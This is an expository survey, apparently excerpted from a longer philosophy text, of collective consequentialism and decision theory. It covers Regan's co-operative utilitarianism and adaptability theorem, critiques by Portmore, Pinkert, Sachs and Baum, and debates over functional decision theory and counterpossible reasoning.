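*Consequentialism and Coordination Problems* (Portmore 2013) has an example that is closer to Whiff and Poof, because the two acts happen at the same time. In it, a driver behind a slow truck will lose her job unless she gets to work on time.

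| | Changes lanes | Stays in her lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerates** | 0 | −10 |
| **Doesn't accelerate** | −10 | −5 |

The driver's best option is to accelerate and change lanes. Doing neither is second best, and doing only one causes a crash. She is so frustrated that she intends to ram the truck, so if she accelerated, she wouldn't change lanes. An actualist who considers only what she does with her foot will therefore say that she ought not to accelerate. Portmore objects that she controls her hands as much as her foot, and that she could both accelerate and change lanes by forming a single intention.

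Nothing Whiff could intend would make Poof push, so the reason for ignoring what the driver's hands would do doesn't apply to what Poof would do. Under Cohen and Timmerman's revised actualism, Whiff should therefore still leave his button alone.

Portmore considers extending possibilism to groups anyway. Whiff would then have to push, because pushing is part of the best pattern that both could carry out if both had the right intentions. If Poof won't push no matter what happens, the result is 0. Portmore compares this to evacuating before a hurricane. Suppose route 1 is worth 2 if the storm takes the first of two paths and −10 if it takes the second, while route 2 is worth −10 if the storm takes the first path and 1 if it takes the second. If the storm is going to take the second path, nobody would recommend route 1 just because the storm could have taken the first path under different conditions.

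The comparison is convincing about what Whiff should do. But Poof, unlike a hurricane, has duties. Under AU, Whiff and Poof may each treat the other's refusal like the weather.

### Adaptability

Regan thinks two ideas make utilitarianism attractive. One is that an individual who does what the correct theory requires should produce the best consequences she can in her circumstances. The other is that if everyone does what the theory requires, they should produce the best consequences they can together. AU guarantees only the first, and the rule "push whatever the other does" guarantees only the second.

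| | Whiff satisfies it while Poof doesn't push | Both satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| **AU** | 6 | 6 or 10 |
| **"Push whatever the other does"** | 0 | 10 |
| **What Regan wants** | 6 | 10 |

Regan calls a theory adaptable if, in every possible situation, the agents who satisfy it produce the best consequences they can together, given the behaviour of those who don't. This has to hold however many people satisfy the theory and whoever they are. For example, if only two members of a group of three satisfy an adaptable theory, those two must produce the best consequences they can together, given what the third does. Guarantees for single individuals and for the whole group don't obviously cover this case.

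### Why no act-based rule is adaptable

Regan proves that no act-based rule can be adaptable. He assumes that, for anything Poof might do, such a rule allows Whiff at least one of his two acts, and that Whiff satisfies the rule if and only if he does an act it allows. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a rule T is both act-based and adaptable, and that Poof doesn't push.
2. If T is adaptable, anyone who satisfies it does the best he can in his circumstances. (This follows from Regan's consistency claim, that each member of a group does his best if the group does.) Pushing would lead to 0 and not pushing leads to 6, so Whiff can't satisfy T by pushing.
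3. T has to allow Whiff something, so it allows him not to push. He therefore satisfies T if he doesn't push, whatever his reasons.
4. The same reasoning applies to Poof. If Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies T by not pushing.
5. Now suppose that neither pushes. Both satisfy T, and the result is 6. But an adaptable rule guarantees 10 when both satisfy it, so T is not adaptable after all.

Step 2 requires that Poof would still not have pushed if Whiff had. Regan can assume this because he counts the actual behaviour of people an agent can't influence as part of the agent's situation. Someone who believes in matching patterns might object that if Poof would have pushed along with Whiff, Whiff's pushing would have led to 10, so Whiff could not have satisfied T by not pushing.

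Act-based rules fail despite this objection. An adaptable theory has to work in every possible situation, and these rules don't work when neither agent would push whatever the other did. The proof therefore only has to assume that two agents could both have constant response patterns, not that response patterns are always constant. Even a rule that considered Poof's whole response pattern, and not just his act, would have to allow Whiff not to push when Poof would refuse whatever Whiff did.

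Regan shows how a theory could avoid this problem by requiring something besides the act. Suppose a theory requires Whiff to push if Poof pushes. If Poof doesn't push, it requires Whiff not to push and to think of a larger number than any Poof is thinking of. It requires the same of Poof, with the roles reversed. If neither pushes, they can't both satisfy the theory, because they can't each think of the larger number. They can both satisfy it only by both pushing. The theory is adaptable in this case, but nobody would accept it, so adaptability alone doesn't make a theory plausible.

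We might try adding a more sensible requirement to AU, namely that agents find the right act by an infallible procedure that takes no time or effort. If neither Whiff nor Poof is going to push, the procedure could correctly identify not pushing as the right act for each. Both would have followed it perfectly, and the result would still be 6. Regan concludes that an adaptable theory needs a procedure that does more than identify the act AU requires.

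### Requiring agents to be ready

Someone who leaves his button alone only because the other agent won't push differs from someone who wouldn't push whatever the other did. AU treats them alike because they do the same thing. In *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015), Pinkert proposes that agents should produce the best consequences in the actual world and also be such that they would act optimally in certain situations that don't arise. He interprets the second requirement, which he adds to AU, as a demand of virtue to do the right thing reliably and for the right reasons.

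If neither agent would push whatever the other did, Whiff does the right act, but he would also have left his button alone if Poof had pushed, and the result would then have been 0. The same is true of Poof, so both fail the added requirement. If Whiff would have pushed with a willing partner, only Poof fails. It is similarly plausible that a golfing doctor has something to apologise for only if he would have carried on playing even with a willing colleague.

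The test can give the wrong result when neither agent can influence the other. Suppose Whiff was eager to push but correctly expected Poof to refuse. If Poof had pushed and the past had been the same, Whiff would still have expected him to refuse, and so would not have pushed. Whiff would then fail the test along with those who didn't care. To avoid this, we have to imagine both that Poof pushes and that Whiff has reason to expect him to.

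But then both agents may pass the test and still produce only 6. Suppose each would push if he expected the other to push, but each expects the other not to. Neither pushes, and each acts rightly given what the other does. The earlier argument that two perfect act utilitarians can't both leave their buttons alone doesn't apply here, because it assumed that Poof would satisfy AU whatever Whiff did, whereas this Poof would push only if he expected Whiff to push.

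A defender of Pinkert could answer that virtuous people who knew each other's characters would expect each other to push. This is plausible, but it adds a requirement about their expectations to the requirement about what they are ready to do. The defender could also choose the test situations so that this pair fails, but it is hard to see what fault the test would then detect.

Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, reject Pinkert's proposal. One reason to be dissatisfied with it is that it doesn't change AU's verdict on the acts, so the golfing doctors still acted rightly by staying away, although they lacked a virtue. Pinkert can reply that this is the correct diagnosis, since either doctor would have made things worse by coming alone.

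### Co-operating with whoever else co-operates

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism (CU), includes requirements about beliefs as well as readiness to co-operate. Each agent ought to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best consequences they can, given what the non-co-operators do. An agent has to be ready to do her part in the best joint plan, identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate, and then do her part in the best plan for that group.

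Regan uses "co-operate" in a demanding sense. Suppose it is in each agent's own interest not to push, but Poof is selfish and wrongly thinks pushing will benefit him. He pushes, Whiff notices and pushes too, and the result is 10. They have not co-operated, because Poof wasn't trying to achieve anything together with Whiff. They also don't co-operate if Poof means well but pushes only because he believes Whiff is selfish and will push by mistake. The table shows what CU requires of Whiff in three cases.

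| Poof | What Whiff must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| would not push whatever Whiff did | recognise that Poof is unwilling, and not push | 6 |
| pushes for a selfish reason | recognise that Poof is pushing anyway, and push | 10 |
| satisfies CU too | recognise that Poof is willing, and push | 10 |

If neither pushes, they can't both have satisfied CU. Two agents who satisfied it would each be willing to co-operate and know that the other was willing. They would also know that their best plan was for both to push, so both would push. So if the result is 6, at least one of them was unwilling or had a false belief. If neither would have pushed, whatever the other did, both have violated CU, although each did what CU would have required of him if he had been the only co-operator.

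CU therefore escapes the theorem because Whiff can leave his button alone and still fail to satisfy CU. In a variation on Portmore's case, an agent called Coop faces an unwilling partner and doesn't push, but only out of inertia, without considering whether the partner is willing. He does the right act without doing everything CU requires.

The result may seem circular. Whiff has to find out whether Poof is co-operating, but Poof is co-operating only if he has correctly identified Whiff as a co-operator, which depends on whether Whiff has correctly identified Poof. Regan found an early version of his idea in the economist Roy Harrod's work. Harrod thought that people should check whether enough others are conscientious before joining a useful practice. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed this suggestion as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan agrees with Harrison that the difficulties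 are serious, but he spends two of his most technical chapters arguing that the idea is sound.

Separating readiness from successful co-operation can break the circle. Whiff and Poof can each be ready to do his part in the best plan for whoever turns out to be willing, even if that is only himself. Each can then discover that the other is ready without first knowing whether they have co-operated. The circle returns if each is ready only on condition that the other is, because it is then consistent either for both to be ready or for neither to be. CU therefore has to require readiness without that condition. An agent loses nothing by being ready when no one else is, since her part is then to make the best of what the others do.

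Portmore takes another objection from earlier work by Barley. A small child may be able to push a button but unable to form any belief about the best joint plan. CU still requires the child to form one, although it is widely accepted that people can't be required to do what they can't do. Regan could limit the theory to agents who can apply it, and they would then treat the child's behaviour as given. The theory would still be adaptable among those agents.

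Portmore prefers to replace the procedure with a duty to have the attitudes that one has decisive reason to have. An agent would then have a duty to do an act if having those attitudes would ensure that she did it. To show why attitudes matter, he imagines that a letter "C" appears on people's foreheads whenever they want everyone to co-operate. Uncoop doesn't want to co-operate, and his partner, Coop, will push if and only if he sees a "C" on Uncoop's forehead. No letter appears, so Coop won't push, and AU requires Uncoop not to push either. But if Uncoop wanted to co-operate and intended to push, the letter would appear, both would push, and the result would be 10. Uncoop could therefore bring about 10 by having these attitudes, but AU doesn't take this into account because it applies only to whether he pushes.

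In this example, Uncoop can influence Coop through the letter. If neither agent can see the other's forehead, Whiff's attitudes do not affect whether Poof pushes. Whiff should still want them to co-operate, because that would produce the most good. Portmore can therefore criticise both agents in the constant case for what they want, without claiming that either could have brought about 10 alone.

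The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, which briefly explains Regan's theory, led to a dispute about whether satisfaction is the right standard. One commenter argued that we should judge a theory by how well agents do if they reliably work out what it recommends and then do it. Other people may predict what such agents would do, and this can affect how those people act. The blogger replied that he wanted to know which theory best expresses the central idea of consequentialism, not which one to follow. However, he agreed that it matters whether agents follow a theory or merely do what it recommends.

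### The cost of the required procedure

Using a decision procedure can itself have consequences. In one of Regan's examples, a mad telepath will blow up Macy's department store if an agent uses CU's procedure. Suppose the explosion is worth −1,000. If Whiff and Poof both satisfy CU, they gain 10 by pushing, but the telepath blows up the store. They would have done better by guessing, since the worst result in their table is 0. Yet CU requires them to use the procedure, which is strange for a theory that is supposed to be about producing good consequences.

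CU is still adaptable by Regan's definition, because he counts only the consequences of the acts and excludes any further effects of the procedure. He admits that this exclusion helps his theory, but thinks the example damages it only slightly.

Sachs (2004) argues in *Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?* that the problem is more serious. An agent can't avoid the explosion by first using CU to decide whether to use CU, since that would set off the explosion too. Sachs also denies that a telepath could threaten AU in the same way, because the threat would be contradictory. Suppose the telepath will destroy the store if and only if the agent satisfies AU. If some act satisfied AU, it would cause the explosion, so an act that didn't satisfy AU would have been better. The first act therefore wasn't the best available and didn't satisfy AU. If no act satisfied AU, there would be no explosion,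 and the best act would satisfy AU.

A telepath could still destroy the store if the agent tried to follow AU. AU would then require her to do the best act without trying to follow AU, which might be very difficult but would not be contradictory. Sachs therefore regards the telepath as a special problem for theories that require more than an act. But act-based theories can't guarantee the best joint result, as Regan proved. Regan accepts that a theory that guaranteed the best results in every case, with all consequences included, is "a logical impossibility".

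Sachs's own example of the failure of AU is a flood. Suppose 600 of a city's 1,000 residents must lay sandbags to save it, and anyone who stays at home can earn money for charity instead. If everyone stays at home, the city floods, but everyone satisfies AU because one person's sandbags would have been useless. If everyone lays sandbags, the city survives, but nobody satisfies AU because any one of them could have stayed at home without endangering the city. So the result can be better when everyone violates AU than when everyone satisfies it. This can't happen with Whiff and Poof, because they both violate AU only when exactly one of them pushes, and the result is then 0.

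Sachs concludes that if no objective theory can always secure the best consequences, we have less reason to think only consequences matter. He suggests looking again at theories that judge an act by what the agent had reason to believe. But the telepath is a problem for CU only because it would be very bad if the store blew up. We can agree that no theory guarantees the best result in every conceivable case and still care just as much about which result we get. Sachs says the rarity of such cases is no defense, because a criterion of right action should have no formal flaws. If Regan is right that the ideal is impossible, no consequentialist theory could meet this standard.

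Fullhart argues more generally that we have no reason to reject a theory merely because people who follow it can achieve its aims less well than they could have. Such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a basis for criticism. AU gives Whiff and Poof clear and consistent directions when each would refuse whatever the other did. It is a weaker basis for criticism, because neither of them violates it, even if both refused out of indifference. A defender of AU can add a separate judgement about their characters, as Pinkert does, or about the pair, as Jackson does.

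### Multi-Agent Consequentialism

In his doctoral dissertation, *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) tries to solve the problem with a theory close to AU. He asks whether people who always do what is right are guaranteed to produce the best results they could together. His practical example is the German government's appeal to citizens to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Critics replied that one household's savings would make almost no difference, and every household could have said the same.

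Baum calls his theory Multi-Agent Consequentialism, and draws on game theory to supplement the usual comparison of consequences when several agents choose. Among the supplements he examines are ways of ranking an agent's acts by their best possible result, by their worst possible result and by their expected value. They don't all agree about the two buttons:

| Ranking by | Pushing | Not pushing | Recommended act |
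|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 10 | 6 | Push |
| Worst possible result | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Expected value, if the other is equally likely to push or not | 5 | 3 | Push |

If both agents rank their acts by the best result each act could have, both push and produce 10. The same happens in Regan's variation on the table, where agents who treat each other as equally likely to push or not produce only 5.

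An agent who would refuse in any case creates a difficulty. If Whiff must push because pushing has the best possible result, he produces 0 when not pushing would have produced 6. If the ranking applies only when the other agent's act is still open, Whiff may refuse to push when Poof is certain to refuse, and Poof may refuse when Whiff is certain to. They then produce 6 again, and neither has done anything wrong. By Regan's theorem, any theory that assesses only acts must give up one of the two guarantees.

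Baum doesn't claim both guarantees for every case. He argues that an improved version of consequentialism can answer his question with "yes" for a broad class of cases, but that the answer is "no" for another important class. He doesn't think this is fatal, because he thinks we can reasonably expect only limited harmony between what is right for each person and what is best for everyone together. A defender of CU will reply that we can expect more in the two-button case if we are willing to require something of Whiff and Poof besides pushing or not pushing.

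## Assessing a shared decision procedure instead of an act

Regan's co-operative utilitarianism adds requirements about what agents believe and are ready to do. Functional decision theory (FDT) instead changes what an agent supposes when she evaluates an act. She still compares acts by their results, but to find the result of an act, she supposes that her decision procedure selects it both for her and for everyone else who uses that procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presented FDT as a rival to both the causal and the evidential rule.

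### How the theory works

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations as its input and gives an act as its output. The agent chooses as follows:

1. She considers the function she is using and the input it has in the present case.
2. For each act open to her, she supposes that the function gives that act as its output.
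3. She works out what would then be different. This includes her own act, the act of anyone who carries out the same function on the same input, any prediction that depends on the function, and the effects of all these. She leaves everything else as it is.
4. She does the act with the highest expected utility.

If F is the function and x its input, the value of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(F(x) = A □→ O) × D(O). This is Gibbard and Harper's formula for U with a different "if" part.

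A twin in the prisoner's dilemma who follows FDT considers what happens under each output of the procedure she shares with the other twin. If it leads to cooperating, both cooperate and she gets 2. If it leads to defecting, both defect and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates. She never considers defecting alone, because one function can't give two outputs for the same input.

| Rule | What she supposes | Her twin's choice |
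|---|---|---|
| Causal | that she does the act | stays the same |
| Evidential | that she learns she does the act | probably matches hers |
| Functional | that their procedure leads to the act | changes with hers |

The evidential rule also favours cooperating with a close enough twin, but it takes every correlation into account. If a condition causes both an illness and a harmless habit, the illness doesn't depend on the output of a sufferer's decision procedure. Under FDT she should therefore keep the habit, as she should under the causal rule.

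The evidential rule and FDT can also disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player thinks there is a 40% chance that her opponent uses exactly her procedure. Otherwise he decides in some unrelated way, but people with his background happen to choose as she does five times out of six. The probability of a match is 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9, so she should cooperate under the evidential rule. Under FDT, only the shared procedure counts. His probability of cooperating would be 0.4 higher if her procedure chose to cooperate than if it chose to defect. This is less than the ½ she needs, so she should defect.

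Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. The calculators don't need a common cause, since aliens who discovered arithmetic independently could have built one. Unlike backtracking, FDT can therefore link two choices that have no shared past. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one had been green.

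If Whiff and Poof share a procedure, pushing leads to 10 and not pushing to 6, so Whiff should push. Agents who share a procedure can still act differently if it chooses a policy, meaning a rule that specifies what to do for each thing they might observe, as in the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. This helps in Regan's other table, where it is best for exactly one of them to push. If the organiser hands out the two different notes, "do what your note says" is worth 4, while always pushing is worth 3 and never pushing is worth 0.

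FDT doesn't by itself escape Regan's theorem about act-based rules. If Whiff and Poof use unrelated procedures and neither would push no matter what the other did, each performs the best act by FDT's standard, and the result is 6. They can rely on getting 10 only if both decide by FDT, from the same beliefs, and know this about each other. This is a requirement on how they decide, as in Regan's own theory.

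### Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher among several forerunners. In his book *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher defended cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on the basis of what he called "subjunctive reciprocity". In ordinary reciprocity, my treating you well causes you to treat me well. In Drescher's version, my cooperating doesn't cause yours, but if we are both good at solving such problems, you would cooperate if cooperating were the solution I reached. He compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself.

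This rests on a more general claim, that we can have a choice about things we can't cause. Drescher imagines a deterministic universe and a description that fits the universe's state a billion years ago if and only if, by the laws of physics, that state leads to his raising his right hand now. If he wants the description to have fitted, he only has to raise his hand. Doing this doesn't change the past, but he thinks it would be fatalistic to keep his hand down for that reason.

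Someone who holds the laws fixed will agree with Drescher about his hand, but someone who allows a small miracle won't, as with the claim Q in Hedden's bets on determinism. Even if Drescher is right, he needs a further argument to extend his claim to another person's choice, since fixed laws don't guarantee that two people would still have been alike.

Drescher compares the dilemma to addition to supply that step. Two people who can add will get the same answer, and two people who solve the dilemma correctly will make the same choice. But if causal decision theorists are right, the correct choice is to defect, and both will do so. To say that both would have done better if cooperating had been correct, Drescher has to suppose that the dilemma had a different solution from its actual one, and FDT faces the same difficulty.

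Drescher also extends the idea beyond two players. Your decision about whether to help a stranger may resemble a third person's decision about whether to help you, even if that person never learns what you did. He sees a connection with Kant's categorical imperative.

### What if everyone did that?

Molly thinks Stephen would make a better president than Leopold, but getting to the polls is inconvenient and one vote is very unlikely to decide the election. Ordinary act consequentialism may well require her to stay home. Many people would ask her what would happen if everyone did that.

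Greene and Levinstein (2020), in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, treat this as a question about what would happen if everyone who decides roughly as Molly does reached the same conclusion. In their theory, generalized act consequentialism, they still judge an act by its expected consequences but use FDT to calculate those consequences. On this theory, Molly should vote if enough of Stephen's supporters are sufficiently like her.

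Rule consequentialists have usually answered the question by assessing rules. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it violates the code that would be best for an overwhelming majority (he sets it at 90%) of each new generation to adopt. Greene and Levinstein object that the figure looks arbitrary. They add that Molly isn't wondering what would happen if teachers taught the next generation not to vote.

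They also explain why the evidential rule is inadequate. If Molly is certain that Stephen's other supporters will vote, her own vote is no evidence about theirs, so the rule allows her to stay at home. Yet people who ask "what if everyone did that?" think she should still vote. Or suppose that Stephen is likely to win only if an economic depression is already inevitable. Voting for him would then be evidence that a depression is coming, which counts against voting under the rule, even though staying at home would do nothing to prevent one.

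A shared procedure doesn't always lead to the best result. If Regan's hundred people all decide as Jones does, they should all join, for a total of 110 units. They would do better if exactly sixty joined and the other forty produced 1 unit each, for a total of 150. People who are alike in every respect can't split up this way unless they randomise, and even then the number who join would vary.

In Greene and Levinstein's most detailed case, the agents differ in how much they want children. Umberto is deciding whether to have children. He thinks half the population decides the way he does, and he takes the other half's choices as given. He also believes there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of the people in his half have children. The theory therefore can't recommend that all of them have children. Greene and Levinstein suggest it would recommend that Umberto have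 children if he is among the third who want them most.

Suppose there are 300 people in Umberto's half. Having a child is worth 6 to each of the 100 who most want one, 3 to each of the next 100 and 1 to each of the rest. A catastrophe has a value of −10,000.

| Who has a child | Number | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | −9,000 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The keenest third | 100 | 600 |
| The middle third | 100 | 300 |

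Umberto has to compare whole policies for this to work. Suppose he is in the middle third and asks only what people in that third should do. If the keenest third are not having children, his own third should, since 300 is better than 0. If the middle third are having children, the keenest third should not, because that would cause the catastrophe. Each group then does its best given what the other does, but the total is 300 when it could have been 600. This is the same problem as in Whiff and Poof, but with groups instead of individuals.

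Greene and Levinstein let the moral theorist decide how similar two procedures have to be, with options ranging from counting only exact copies of the agent's procedure to counting every decision procedure anywhere. The choice matters in another of their cases, in which Jimmy wants a can of cola from a company whose mine is making people ill. The company will close the mine only if enough people stop buying the drink. Jimmy should not buy the can if many customers count as similar to him, but he may if very few do.

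They regard this freedom as a virtue, because it is also unclear who "everyone" is in the original question. But if the other customers would buy the cola whatever Jimmy decided, classing them as similar to him won't close the mine. And if we adjust the standard of similarity until the theory fits our moral convictions, as Greene and Levinstein propose, the theory can't be our reason for holding those convictions. The standard seems no less arbitrary than Hooker's 90% unless there is some fact about which people's choices depend on the same procedure.

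### When two agents use the same procedure

Imperfect similarity can be treated as uncertainty about whether the other agent uses one's own procedure. Greene and Levinstein imagine Aomame, who follows FDT, in a prisoner's dilemma with Randolf, who picks at random between FDT and causal decision theory. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $10 and a lone cooperator nothing. Let s be the probability that Randolf picks FDT, and suppose that he then decides as Aomame does. If her procedure leads her to cooperate, her expected payoff is $5s. If it leads her to defect, Randolf defects too, whichever theory he picked, and she gets $1. She should therefore cooperate if s is above 0.2.

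This works for a mixture of two exact procedures, but not for a player whose procedure differs slightly from Aomame's, perhaps because he weighs risks a little more heavily. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that FDT needs a theory of similarity between procedures and doesn't yet have one. It does say that a prediction can depend on your procedure without the predictor having a copy of it. In its main example, Death predicts where people will be and goes to meet them there. He may look them up in a reliable appointment book, and the book's entry for you still depends on your procedure's output. But if a predictor looks only at your eye colour, his prediction doesn't depend on your procedure, even if eye colour predicts people's choices very well.

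In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) thinks that most realistic predictors would be more like the second kind. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should then take both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to help motivate the theory.

MacAskill also points out that cases range continuously from a mere physical cause to a predictor who understands the agent, and he argues that somewhere in that range a tiny physical change would switch FDT's verdict. A switch matters little if the two options are about equally good at that point. This is true under the evidential rule, where a twin switches from defecting to cooperating when the probability of a match passes 0.75. MacAskill's objection is serious if dependence is all or nothing, because an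 option's value could then jump sharply. If dependence came in degrees, the values would change gradually, but defining those degrees would require the missing theory of similarity.

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which procedure a physical system carries out. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it means the opposite, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines determines which interpretation is right. On a loose enough interpretation, part of the US economy might also be computing an agent's decision function, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

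This matters more for Molly and Umberto, who have to decide which strangers to include, than for twins who are physical duplicates. We have no reason to interpret one twin's brain differently from the other's, so the twins use the same procedure on any consistent interpretation.

In reply to MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski said that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. He also thinks the underlying problems affect other decision theories. But a causal decision theorist can know that she has no influence on someone in another room even if she doesn't know what function that person's brain computes.

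### Supposing that a computation came out differently

Suppose the twins share a procedure and it leads to defecting. To say what they would have got otherwise, we have to suppose that a fixed function gave a different output for the same input. This is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is called a counterpossible. On Lewis's account, all counterpossibles are trivially true, because there is no possible situation in which the "if" part holds. So "if our procedure had led to cooperating, I would have got 2" and "if our procedure had led to cooperating, I would have got 0" are both true.

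*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two ways of doing better. The paper concerns updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT in which agents also suppose that their decision procedure gives different outputs. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical players, with the same payoffs as Bonanno's.

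The first attempt uses a diagram like Pearl's for the two executioners, with the shared procedure replacing the captain. To evaluate cooperating, one sets the procedure's output to "cooperate" and follows the arrows to both players' acts. The method also works for an opponent who matches the agent's choice 80% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate.

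The diagram is hard to draw because someone has to recognise when two systems carry out the same procedure, even if one is a program in an unfamiliar language. It is also unclear which other procedures should change with the agent's. A program that refers to her procedure and copies its output clearly should, but some programs are correlated with her procedure without referring to it, and others use a rough model of her. Soares and Fallenstein give no rule for these cases. In their later paper, Yudkowsky and Soares assume the diagram is given and call how to find it perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

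The second attempt replaces the diagram with a search for mathematical proofs. The algorithm receives exact descriptions of the agent and her environment, and a list of outcomes from best to worst. Working down the list, it looks for a proof that some act leads to each outcome, and it selects the first act for which it finds one. For the twins, it begins with 3. There is no proof that either act leads to 3, since if one player defects, the other does too. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and selects cooperating.

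But the "if" in these proofs is the material conditional, so Regan's objection applies again. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, with results of 3, 2 and 1, and her program always chooses Low. One can prove that she doesn't choose Med, so one can also prove "If she chooses Med, the result is 3", because its "if" part is false. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it will wrongly identify Med as her best option.

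The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choice. If there were a proof that it doesn't select a certain act, there would also be a proof that this act leads to the best outcome on the list. The algorithm would then select either that act or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. Selecting that act would contradict the proof that it doesn't. So if any act is provably excluded, the algorithm gets the best outcome anyway, and if none is, there are no misleading proofs of this kind. Bonanno assumes something similar by requiring a deliberator to consider each of her acts possible.

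Even so, the algorithm defines the best choice but is not a practical method for finding it, because no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. It can't deal with outcomes that depend on chance. It may also fail to find a proof when the other players are searching for proofs about what it will do. And it can't reliably determine what would have been best for somebody else, which we need to know to judge whether Whiff did the right thing.

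Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though it may be a necessary truth. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is less optimistic. He reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and has three worries about its impossible suppositions:

- When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT worked like that, anything at all would be the case if the procedure had a different output.
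- An agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because basic arithmetic may rule out what she is supposing.
- It is unclear what else to hold fixed. If FDT had led to a different choice in one problem, would it still have led to the same choices in others? If not, an agent might have to choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

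The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who is still deliberating, because she doesn't yet know what her procedure will lead to, just as nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is true. The comparison is less helpful once she has defected and we ask whether she should have cooperated, because we are then supposing something we know to be impossible.

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who cooperates in this problem, which is a contingent claim. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent imagines using a different function, and found that it doesn't avoid the difficulty, because she also has to imagine that everyone who predicts her would have predicted differently. Similarly, a twin who supposes that she is a cooperative kind of person must add that her twin would have been that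 kind of person too. Leslie's critics can reject this step.

Defenders of FDT sometimes reply that the causal rule also requires impossible suppositions, since an agent has to imagine her body doing one thing while her decision function gives another output. Schwarz answers that someone who asks what would happen if she took one box can imagine having decided to take it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a forum post of June 2026, similarly argues about determinism that an agent using the causal rule holds fixed what doesn't depend causally on her act, but needn't also suppose that the initial conditions determine some other act. Greene and Levinstein note that the causal rule involves small miracles, but a miracle breaks only the laws of nature, and it is possible for those laws to be different, while it is impossible for a sum to come out differently.

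### The cooperation game

If impossible suppositions make sense for someone who doesn't yet know how her procedure will come out, the dependence between two choices may itself be relative to what a player knows. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, has an example. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Someone truthfully tells Player 2 one of two things:

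- She will inevitably make the same decision as Player 1.
- Player 1 will definitely choose A.

Player 2 chooses A in both cases, so both statements are true. The two cases differ physically only in what she hears. But when she considers choosing B, in the first case she imagines that Player 1 also chooses B, and in the second that Player 1 still chooses A. The post concludes that conditionals like those in FDT concern a player's state of knowledge more than the physical state of the universe. One commenter, who had worked on the proof-based approach, agreed that such conditionals are about what an agent will prove, not what is true.

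Choosing B is worth 0 whichever way she imagines it, so the difference doesn't affect her choice in this game, but it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Player 1 is going to cooperate. If Player 2 hears only that they will choose alike, she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. If she hears only that Player 1 will cooperate, she expects 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so she defects. Her best option seems to depend on which fact she hears, even though Player 1 cooperates in both cases.

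In the first case, though, the informant's statement that the players would choose alike was true only because Player 2 was going to cooperate on hearing it. If she had defected anyway and Player 1 had still cooperated, the statement would have been false. She may therefore have been told only a pair of material conditionals, and Regan showed that such a pair can't establish what she ought to do. The word "inevitably" suggests something stronger, but nothing in the physical description of the game corresponds to it.

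The lesson of the game is easier to accept if we judge choices by the agent's beliefs, as Bonanno does, or by expected consequences, as Greene and Levinstein do. A player with good reason to model her opponent as matching her can rationally act on that model. The lesson is harder to reconcile with objective AU, under which what Whiff should do depends on how Poof would actually behave. An onlooker who knew everything about both players would not need either model.

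### Why a dependence without influence should count

Even if all these difficulties were resolved, and a twin knew that her choice and the other twin's depended on the same procedure, she would still have no influence on what happens in the other room. Schwarz thinks she should defect and calls FDT's advice in such cases "insane", but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

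Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that people who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies with a case in which they don't. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children. A man in his position who followed the causal rule would decide not to, and would have a much better life.

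A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the case is inconsistent, since every ancestor back to the first would have needed the same reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice to be only probably the same as the son's. The case is then coherent, and it is awkward for FDT because the son's existence isn't in doubt when he decides.

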